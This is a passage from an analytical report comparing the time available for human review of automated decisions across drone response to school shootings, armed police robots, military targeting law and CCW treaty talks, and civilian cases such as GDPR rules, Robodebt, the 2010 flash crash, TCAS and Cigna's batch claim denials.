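The pilots are hundreds of miles from any gunman, but they still have to act quickly to protect the pupils. The company aims to respond to an alarm within five seconds, locate the attacker within 15 and stop him within 60, according to NewsNation's *Texas startup using drones to stop active school shooters* (2026). That would leave 45 seconds between finding a suspect and stopping him, far more than the two seconds Felix had. But Blad describes the aim as confronting the attacker within 15 seconds, which would leave almost no time to check that he is the right person.

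A drone pilot can gain time by slowing down. At 60 mph, a drone covers the last ten metres of a corridor in less than 0.4 seconds, too little time for the pilot to recognise a phone or a police badge. A pilot who hovers for five seconds can get a better look and risks only the drone, but the attacker also has five more seconds to shoot.

Staff in the company's control room investigate an alert while they activate the drones, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026). They can also talk to the teachers who raised it. This is sensible, as long as launching a drone doesn't commit the pilot to using force. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant quoted by Blad, expects confusion because several teachers may press their buttons while the attacker moves to another part of the building.

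False alarms will probably far outnumber attacks. If 1,000 schools had the drones and each raised one false alarm every two years, the pilots would respond to 500 false alarms a year. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths nationwide between January and 21 May 2026. Pilots would therefore nearly always find frightened pupils, teachers and arriving police. Curtis Lavarello, another school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer he feared that pilots making split-second decisions would target a fleeing student or mistake an officer for the attacker.

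Local police in Georgia are due to train with the drones, which should help pilots recognise officers, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* (2026). Florida plans to measure response times, count violent incidents and ask parents, pupils and staff whether they feel safer. None of these measures would show how often pilots pick out the wrong person. If response time is the main measure of success, pilots will have little reason to double-check.

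### More time, or easier force

In June 2026, Sacramento County sheriff's deputies disarmed a suspect with a drone carrying a magnet, according to *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026). The drone let them do this from a distance, so no deputy had to approach an armed man and decide in an instant whether he was about to fire.

The law might also encourage remote operators to wait. Under Graham, an immediate threat to officers or others helps to justify force, so an operator should find it harder to defend a hasty decision if the officers are out of range and no bystanders are present. This is an inference from the Graham test, and none of these rulings dealt with a remote operator.

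The main objection is that police may use force more often when doing so puts no officers at risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes arming any police robot or drone, whether a person or software controls it. It warns of "mission creep", in which police gradually use a technology for more than its original purpose, and wants bans to cover pepper spray, tasers and ramming as well. In 2022, the company Axon halted work on a drone carrying a taser after a mass resignation from its ethics board, whose members worried about students being stunned and about hackers.

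Both effects could occur at once. Suppose that in 100 standoffs, police without armed robots use force ten times and are wrong twice. With robots, they take more care but use force 30 times and are wrong three times. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the number of people hurt by mistake rises from two to three. These numbers are invented, and there are too few real cases to estimate either effect. Dallas was an extreme emergency, so it is weak evidence of what police would do if armed robots were routine.

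In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) writes for the EFF that many Americans are realising no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is too sweeping for California, where police need approval from an elected body or similar authority for such equipment. San Francisco used this process to reverse its policy within a week, but another local vote could change it again.

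An unarmed robot gives officers most of the extra time that an armed one would. It can carry a camera or a telephone into a building while officers stay behind cover. San Francisco continued to allow this use. Arming the robot helps mainly when people would die if police waited, as in a school shooting, and then the remote operator has to hurry too.

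## Laws of war, military policy and treaty talks on time for human judgement

Court rulings on split-second decisions by police to use force are a poor guide to what a military reviewer has to check, because police may normally shoot only someone who poses an immediate threat, while soldiers in a war may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep. Under the laws of war, the reviewer must establish that the target is military and that the attack won't do excessive harm to civilians, but no treaty sets a minimum time for these checks.

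### Duties before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. But the US government accepts that existing humanitarian law requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

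Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The precautions in Article 57 require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

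Some of these checks take much longer than others. An object approaching a warship at 900 metres per second is almost certainly a weapon, but confirming that a man in a block of flats is a fighter may take days of surveillance. Judging proportionality requires estimating both the harm to civilians nearby and the military advantage of the attack.

A limit on civilian deaths fixed in advance can make the proportionality check much faster. The Lieber Institute cites accounts that Israeli rules in Gaza permitted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member, and substantially more for a senior commander. A reviewer needs only seconds to compare such a limit with the estimated number of people in the building. This comparison leaves out the other half of the legal test, the military advantage of the attack, which may be almost nothing when the target is one particular low-ranking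 fighter. Officers with 20 seconds per target are unlikely to weigh that advantage, although defenders of such limits can reply that they are only ceilings and that officers must still judge each attack below them.

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings normally used by civilians, such as schools. In principle, a reviewer who runs out of time before resolving such a doubt must therefore not attack.

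The presumption of civilian status helps only if the reviewer has a doubt, and a short check raises few doubts. Someone who checks only whether a target is male will rarely find a reason to think he is a civilian. The published accounts of the Minab strike don't describe anyone who approved it wondering whether the building was a school.

States also disagree about how much doubt is enough to rule out an attack. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50's presumption applies only when there is substantial doubt and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. On that reading, a crew who believe a cruise missile is coming at them may fire with some doubt left, as the crew who shot down flight 752 apparently did. They would still have to show that they had made whatever checks were feasible.

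### When commanders choose the pace

States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions this way. By this definition, an hour of checking isn't feasible when an enemy launcher is about to fire.

Feasibility is harder to judge when an organisation has created the shortage of time. Suppose a commander asks an analyst to clear 400 names in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the commander. The analyst has no time for longer checks, but the commander could have allowed 12 minutes for each name by asking for 40, so more checking was feasible for the commander.

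If this reading is right, lack of time can excuse the analyst without excusing the commander. The European court reasoned similarly about the Gibraltar shootings, finding that the soldiers had acted on an honest belief but that the state was responsible for how it had run the operation. However, the protocol doesn't mention tempo, so this reading is an inference from the word "feasible" and from who has the duty.

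The best defence for a commander who allowed little time for human review is that military considerations also matter under the law. An air force may need to strike before enemy aircraft leave the ground, and no army has unlimited analysts. If every staff shortage made an attack unlawful, a poor country could hardly defend itself. The argument is much weaker when the target is a building that will still be there next week.

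Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. An outside investigator would need to know how long each reviewer spent on each target, what evidence was available and what consequences a delay would have had, and the military that carried out the attack holds nearly all that information.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define them. Just Security explains that the right level depends on factors including the weapon's function, how it might fail and the time available to engage.

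So having less time to decide can lower the standard that applies. This makes sense for a ship's crew with 12 seconds to stop a missile. But the phrase does not distinguish between time pressure created by the enemy and time pressure created by a commander. An officer who demanded 1,000 strikes in a day could argue that a few seconds of judgement per target were appropriate to that pace.

The directive comes closer to this distinction in its exemptions from senior review. One exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships, but only against time-critical or saturation attacks, where the threat itself leaves little time. Another exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to weapons that target objects rather than people.

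The exemptions remove a step that happens long before any attack, so they don't change how many seconds the operators have. The argument for the first exemption is that crews need these defences and can use them only against nearby threats. The restriction to objects still leaves people at risk, because an airliner is also an object, and a system or crew that mistakes one for a missile could kill everyone on board.

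The update that President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 was due in early September. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints, according to Liang's Arms Control Association article, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

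### The bills in Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The table draws on Just Security's comparison of them. The last column adds the question about time that each provision raises.

| Sponsors | Provision on human review | Open question about time |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sort AI capabilities by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to life | Does a higher level mean a longer review? |
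| Schiff | Operators can activate, stop or disable a system and must assess whether its outputs are lawful | How long does the legal assessment get? |
| Gillibrand | Uncertain or anomalous outputs go to a person for additional review | Does the attack wait for that review? |
| Kelly | Commanders and operators must understand the context in which a weapon operates | Who ensures they have time to learn it? |
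| Slotkin | A system that uses force must make no more errors than trained human operators | How long do the humans get in the comparison? |
| Kelly and Cotton | The Pentagon must study how AI affects people's performance and skills | Will the study measure review times? |

Gillibrand's provision would do the most to direct time to the cases that need it. If a system produced 1,000 recommendations a day and marked 50 as uncertain, spending half an hour on each of those 50 would take 25 hours of staff time. Without extra staff, reviewers would have to take that time from the other 950 cases. The rule would also miss mistakes that a system rated with high confidence, such as those of the Air Force's experimental targeting program.

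Testers can measure whether a system meets Slotkin's error standard, but the result depends on which humans they compare it with and how much time those humans have. A system could easily match operators who had 20 seconds per target but do worse than the same operators given ten minutes. The standard also limits only the error rate, so the number of mistaken strikes could still rise with the number of targets.

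The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its text from the Coons and Reed bill when it finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, give operators adequate monitoring data and include ways to intervene or stop. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The committee combined these safeguards with a call to "maximize uses" of the technology.

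Its draft would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could help supply the missing records of air defence crews who rightly held fire, but only if crews reported their near misses. The draft also gives an important testing role to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving a minimum review time out of the bills, since a minute is too long to wait when some missiles are incoming and far too short to review a strike on most buildings. But a right to intervene is little use to someone who can't work out in time whether to use it. The Patriot crew in 2003, for example, were free not to fire but had too little time to judge whether they should.

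The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its policy, but leave more decisions to the department. When Liang's article appeared in the summer, neither committee's wording on human judgement had become law, and it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate text.

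### Britain

Britain is also trying to speed up its targeting. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review announced a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

In treaty talks, British diplomats have argued that control comes from a whole system of measures, some in place long before an attack. Their delegate warned that negotiators could miss important safeguards if they focused narrowly on one point in a weapon's life, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a Geneva session. The Patriot record supports this, because tighter criteria set before the war might have saved the Tornado. The risk is that everyone involved relies on safeguards elsewhere in the system. At Minab, some staff reportedly thought the software would catch old data.

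### The draft treaty language

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on possible elements of an agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

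The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of 18 December 2025, defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. According to the United Nations, the chair explained on the last day of the talks that the definition depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. It could therefore cover a drone that can attack on its own, even if its users currently approve every strike. But it leaves out software that only recommends targets, so the text would not protect the reviewers in Gaza and Iran who had long lists to clear.

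The central sentence called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The draft then listed measures for achieving this:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention;
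- deactivation "in a timely manner", or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

Several of these measures involve time, but none sets a minimum time for a person to review an attack. The limit on duration covers how long the weapon may operate, so a weapon allowed to run for ten minutes could still leave its supervisor two seconds to stop each attack. The draft's closest thing to a standard for review time is the word "timely", which it does not quantify.

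### The American objection

At a session in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. More than 70 states at the session supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute.

The strongest American argument is that no single standard can suit every weapon. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a defensive system against drones, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) in a crowded city. A rule strict enough to protect the city's residents might leave soldiers defenceless against drones. US officials also argue that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it, and that commanders remain responsible whatever the machine does.

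"Context-appropriate" seems to answer the first point, since it allows control to vary. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether control is a separate duty or just one way to meet existing duties. Israel's delegate took the second view at the session in late August and early September. He argued that the text should focus on the legal outcome, and that humanitarian law doesn't require a human determination for each use. On this view, how anyone reached the decision doesn't matter if the weapon attacks only lawful targets.

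However, humanitarian law already regulates some of the process of planning and carrying out attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets and call off unlawful attacks, and the British delegate pointed out that it depends on judgements about expected effects and military advantage. Israel isn't a party to the protocol, so this argument is weaker there.

Pakistan's delegate made a sharper objection, which also applies to the American phrase. He argued that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is the ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Likewise, an analyst who spends 20 seconds on each target may act carefully and in good faith but still have no real chance of catching a mistake.

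The US side could answer that a commander who sends a weapon into a crowded street knowing it can't be stopped has already failed to take precautions. That is probably right in such an obvious case, but it is less convincing when the commander honestly expects the weapon to work as intended.

### Singapore and the last few seconds

In the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegation argued most directly from lack of time, in response to an Irish proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore's delegate said this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon and be impossible in practice. In air defence, threats can arrive within seconds, and a person would be unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in that time.

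The evidence largely supports Singapore's position on the fastest threats, which may leave a ship's crew only about two seconds to respond. Crews in the Red Sea had somewhat longer, but the crew of the USS Carney still relied on responses planned beforehand.

Norway's delegate replied that the Irish wording didn't require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the system at the point when the law requires one. He also suggested adding that people may need to reassess as circumstances change, since Article 57 requires constant care.

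Suppose a ship's crew switch its defences to automatic for two hours, and after one hour they learn that an airliner has been diverted towards them. On Norway's reading, they need a way to turn off the automatic mode or exclude the airliner, which they may have several minutes to do, but they don't need to be able to interrupt each 12-second engagement. This answers most of Singapore's objection, although it wouldn't protect an aircraft that appears without warning and that the system has already misclassified.

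The two sides were closer than their argument over wording suggests. The Red Cross delegate agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said that in her organisation's view it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Pakistan's delegate welcomed a US suggestion that people could put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. The main disagreement was over whether a careful decision before activation is always enough.

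Diplomats therefore spent a long time on the order of a few words. The chair had suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the new order because the old one could suggest continuing human control over the system. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" linked to both nouns. Pakistan feared that "control" alone could be read to mean a machine might control itself.

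### The Red Cross's case for limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that limits what autonomous weapons can target, as well as requiring human judgement. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow the rest to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

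Both limits would remove decisions that are especially hard to make quickly. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while they are using it. The ICRC warns that the bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes, so someone would have to check again just before the attack. Decisions about people are even harder, because a fighter becomes protected on surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, and this can happen in a moment.

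The ICRC also fears that autonomous anti-personnel weapons would spread to police forces and criminals. Using them in law enforcement would probably breach human rights law, which allows such force only when absolutely necessary. A machine that fires when it detects a person has no obvious way to determine whether force meets that standard.

These proposals are compatible with Singapore's example. An incoming missile is military by nature, so a ship could still shoot it down automatically. This is a strong point in the ICRC's favour, because its main limits wouldn't restrict the case where people have the least time. However, the limits wouldn't prevent misidentification.

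The limits would also have military disadvantages. An enemy could launch drones from an ordinary lorry, which is a military target only because of how it is used, and the defender might have just seconds to destroy it before the next launch. A person could still approve the strike, but a jammed radio link might make that impossible. Russia's delegate went further in September, claiming that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm under humanitarian law. He offered no evidence, though a weapon that recognised targets better than a frightened soldier could well reduce harm.

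Treaty supporters think having no firm limits would be worse. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when or where. If so, the person who activates a weapon is judging a category of targets, and extra time before activation can't help that person learn who will be standing beside the target when it is hit.

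Yet even the ICRC's preferred text would leave time limits to later judgement, as its delegate told the experts that the measures set no precise maximum for the area or duration of an operation. She asked negotiators to restore the explicit reference to the number of engagements, which the chair's latest text had dropped. Norway explained that a cap on that number would force the weapon to stop until someone reauthorised it, giving people a moment to reconsider.

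### What states decided in 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus at a session that ended in the early hours of 5 September. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch called the agreed elements a "monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as significantly watered down.

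The report created no new legal obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the explicit understanding that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing law and didn't require constant direct control. A state that reads the phrase this way can accept it without giving its reviewers more time.

The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. Many states wanted it to authorise negotiations on a binding protocol, with the talks to finish by 2028. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it.

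The conference ended on the morning of 21 November without authorising treaty negotiations. Instead, states gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether the instrument is binding after the group has drafted it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2 am, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 am, after reported Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

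The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both assessments can be right, because the experts must now produce an instrument, but Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming binding.

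Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could then agree on firm limits without Russian or American consent, but the limits would bind only the countries that joined, and even those might leave under pressure. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that several European states had recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of threats from Russia. The case for staying in the CCW is that it includes the countries with the most advanced weapons, but the talks there have so far produced a text that those countries can accept without changing how long anyone has to review an attack.

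## Comparison with automated decisions outside combat and policing

Since 2018, European law has restricted decisions about loans, jobs and benefits that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Pilots and drivers rely on systems that issue instructions or act within seconds, without anyone approving each action first. Either arrangement could be a model for weapons and police alerts, depending on how similar the settings are. The table compares the settings on five points.

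| Setting | Review window | Can anyone undo a wrong action? | Is waiting safe? | Does an opponent exploit delay? | Can the affected person object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, benefit or visa | Days to months | Usually, but slowly | Usually | No | Yes |
| Insurance claim after treatment | Weeks | Usually | Yes | No | Yes, afterwards |
| Share trading | Milliseconds, or minutes during a pause | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Yes, if everyone stops | Yes | Yes, afterwards |
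| Aircraft on a collision course | Under a minute | A needless climb rarely does harm | No | No | Pilots can, but the rules tell them to comply |
| Car about to crash | A second or two | A needless stop rarely does harm | No | No | The driver can often override |
| Missile approaching a ship | Seconds to a minute or so | No | No | Yes | No |
| Strike on a fixed building | Hours or days | No | Usually | Sometimes | No |
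| Police stop after an alert | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Often | A suspect may get away | Yes, on the spot |

The military rows differ from each other about as much as they differ from the civilian rows. A strike on a building is closer to a visa application than to missile defence in how much time is available and how safe it is to wait.

### What regulators count as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit or an online loan would normally count as such a decision. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, another law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent,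 it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision is made. Real involvement beforehand keeps the decision outside Article 22, and intervention afterwards gives the affected person a second chance. The first option gives organisations an incentive to hire someone to sign whatever the computer produces. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection regulator, quotes European guidelines that rule this out. Under those guidelines, organisations can't escape the law by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

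The Dutch guide lists timing and workload among the things that make a review meaningful, and it gives examples of errors a reviewer could catch. Software might treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. A reviewer would spot the comma in seconds, but would need access to a calendar, or permission to ask, to learn about the appointment.

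Factors other than time limit human review in two other examples. In one, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because software has scored the applicant nine. It is hard to defend a hunch against a number, and an analyst with misgivings about a high-confidence target would have the same difficulty. In the other, an insurance intermediary tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, so they would not be free to judge a claim even if they had all day for it.

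In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This can be true even if a person at the lender gives the final approval.

Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law used to ban automated decisions with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 it has generally permitted them with safeguards. The police rule that Fussey and Murray described in 2019 has also changed. Police may now automate a wider range of significant decisions, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as face scans. They can also skip the safeguards for limited reasons, such as national security, if a person properly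 reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

Organisations still need to know whether a human has been involved, because that determines whether the safeguards apply. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
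- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data behind the decision.

The reviewer must do this for every person, so occasional spot checks don't count. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as review either, because the designers finish long before anyone's case arrives. The guidance is compatible with the British position in Geneva that early safeguards help to control a weapon, because the regulator allows organisations to automate decisions and only stops them from describing those decisions as human. But the guidance does suggest a useful question about any weapon, namely which person looked at the particular case.

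The guidance sets no minimum time for a review, and employers have shown how easily one can become cursory. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on recruitment software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the regulator often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the candidates marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Only the green candidates get a human decision, even though the manager clicks the button for both groups.

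Managers save time by reading only the applications that software ranks highest. Reading 500 applications for five minutes each takes almost 42 hours, while reading the top 60 takes five. The employer loses little if the software wrongly rejects a good candidate, because nobody finds out. Managers hurry even though the work isn't urgent and they could extend the deadline or ask a colleague to help.

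A reviewer in Gaza who checked only that a target was male would fail most of the regulator's tests. However, data protection law doesn't govern military operations, and its main remedy, contesting the decision afterward, wouldn't help someone killed in a bombing.

### Robodebt and the limits of later correction

A slow decision is safer only if someone can stop it from doing harm during the review. A visa applicant who is wrongly refused can appeal or apply again. But if officials deport a refugee before the appeal, a later ruling may come too late. A benefit office's correction may also come too late for a tenant who lost their home while waiting for it.

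In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, people had months to correct errors, but the system went on producing them. The government wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The scheme spread the annual income evenly across the year and treated any gap between the averaged and reported earnings as a likely debt.

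For someone with irregular work, averaging produced earnings that never existed. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year without claiming benefits, then lost the job and spent the second half on benefits, earning nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such gaps themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the averaged figure could stand, and the government could take the money from their benefits or tax refunds. Inaction therefore favoured the automated result, as it does when a weapon fires unless somebody vetoes the attack.

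People could appeal their debts, and some won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard first appeals ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department accepted these rulings without appealing to a higher level, where rulings were public, and corrected only the debts of the people who had won. It kept using averaging for everyone else.

The government conceded in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When a judge of the same court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people before that concession, and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, deaths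 that refunds could not undo.

The government had removed most of Robodebt's human reviewers, so the scheme didn't fail because they were rushed. But it weakens the idea that an appeal makes up for a poor initial check. Appeals depend on people who are frightened, busy or unsure of their rights, and a correction in one case helps others only if the organisation is willing to learn from it. Similarly, before the Minab strike, one analyst's discovery never reached the targeting database.

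### A market that can stop

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the joint report by the two main US market regulators, a large investor had begun selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

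Nobody could have reviewed those trades one by one, but a pause helped. At 2:45 pm, the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise. Some individual shares had meanwhile sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal.

Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Under the current rules, trading stops for five minutes if a share's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds. That gives people time to find out whether the price reflects news or a fault. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 pauses made it harder for traders to value funds that held the paused shares.

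Opposing traders in a market exploit delay and deceive one another's machines. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders he intended to cancel, although how much he contributed to the 2010 crash is disputed. A trading pause still works because the exchange can stop both sides at once and nobody is hurt while they wait. In Scharre's "flash war", a commander who halted only his own weapons would have to trust the enemy to do the same, and missiles already in flight would keep going.

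### An order from the machine

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are less than about a minute from colliding, TCAS warns the pilots. If the danger continues, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, most of them schoolchildren.

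The controller was working two screens alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had shut down his main telephone system and part of his collision warning equipment. His employer had therefore left him much less time than he needed. The Russian crew's shortage of time was unavoidable. They had half a minute to choose between two contradictory orders, and the instructions on board didn't make clear which took priority.

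The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flying standards, then made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but under the rule they should not spend their few seconds deciding whether they agree with it, which is close to the opposite of human approval.

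The rule makes sense because each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. A pilot who overrides TCAS, even for a good reason, may move into the path of an aircraft that is following its half of the plan. Both crews want the same outcome, their systems use compatible software, and the task is narrow. A needless climb usually just uses some extra fuel and causes minor disruption in the cabin.

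Missile defence has a similarly short decision window but lacks most of the other conditions that help TCAS work. An attacker won't send a truthful signal or accept a coordinated manoeuvre. Friendly aircraft do cooperate, through their identification equipment, but the Tornado's equipment had failed. TCAS has a similar weakness, since it can't detect an aircraft that transmits nothing. It takes no action in that case, whereas the Patriot's software treated the missing signal as evidence of an enemy.

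### Braking before the driver can

Automatic emergency braking leaves even less time for human review. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before slowing down, and the takeover studies suggest that a distracted driver needs several seconds to understand the scene. If the system had to wait for the driver's approval, the car would hit the obstacle first. The system usually sounds a warning and then brakes, and in many cars the driver can override it by steering or pressing the accelerator.

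There is good evidence that automatic braking in cars works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as comparable cars without them. Its researchers could compare thousands of crashes, and also found that automatic braking for pedestrians made no clear difference on unlit roads at night. The Patriot missile system's 11 engagements in 2003 were too few to reveal that kind of pattern.

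The harm done by a false alarm matters at least as much. If a car braked needlessly nine times for every crash it prevented, drivers would complain and a few might be hit from behind, but the system could still save lives. A ship that shot down nine airliners for every missile would be a catastrophe. Stopping is a fairly safe default on most roads. Air defence has no equivalent, because people die if the crew holds fire against a real missile or mistakes an airliner for one and shoots it down.

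People's comfort with automatic braking doesn't transfer easily to weapons. Similar comfort might extend to a vehicle's defences against rocket-propelled grenades, where the task is narrow and no person could react in time. Even there, the interceptor may injure someone nearby, and the enemy will look for ways to trigger it.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Unlike all the fast cases so far, health insurance claims involve neither an emergency nor a rival. In March 2023, ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company records that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

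Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said, which would be a fifth of a second per claim.

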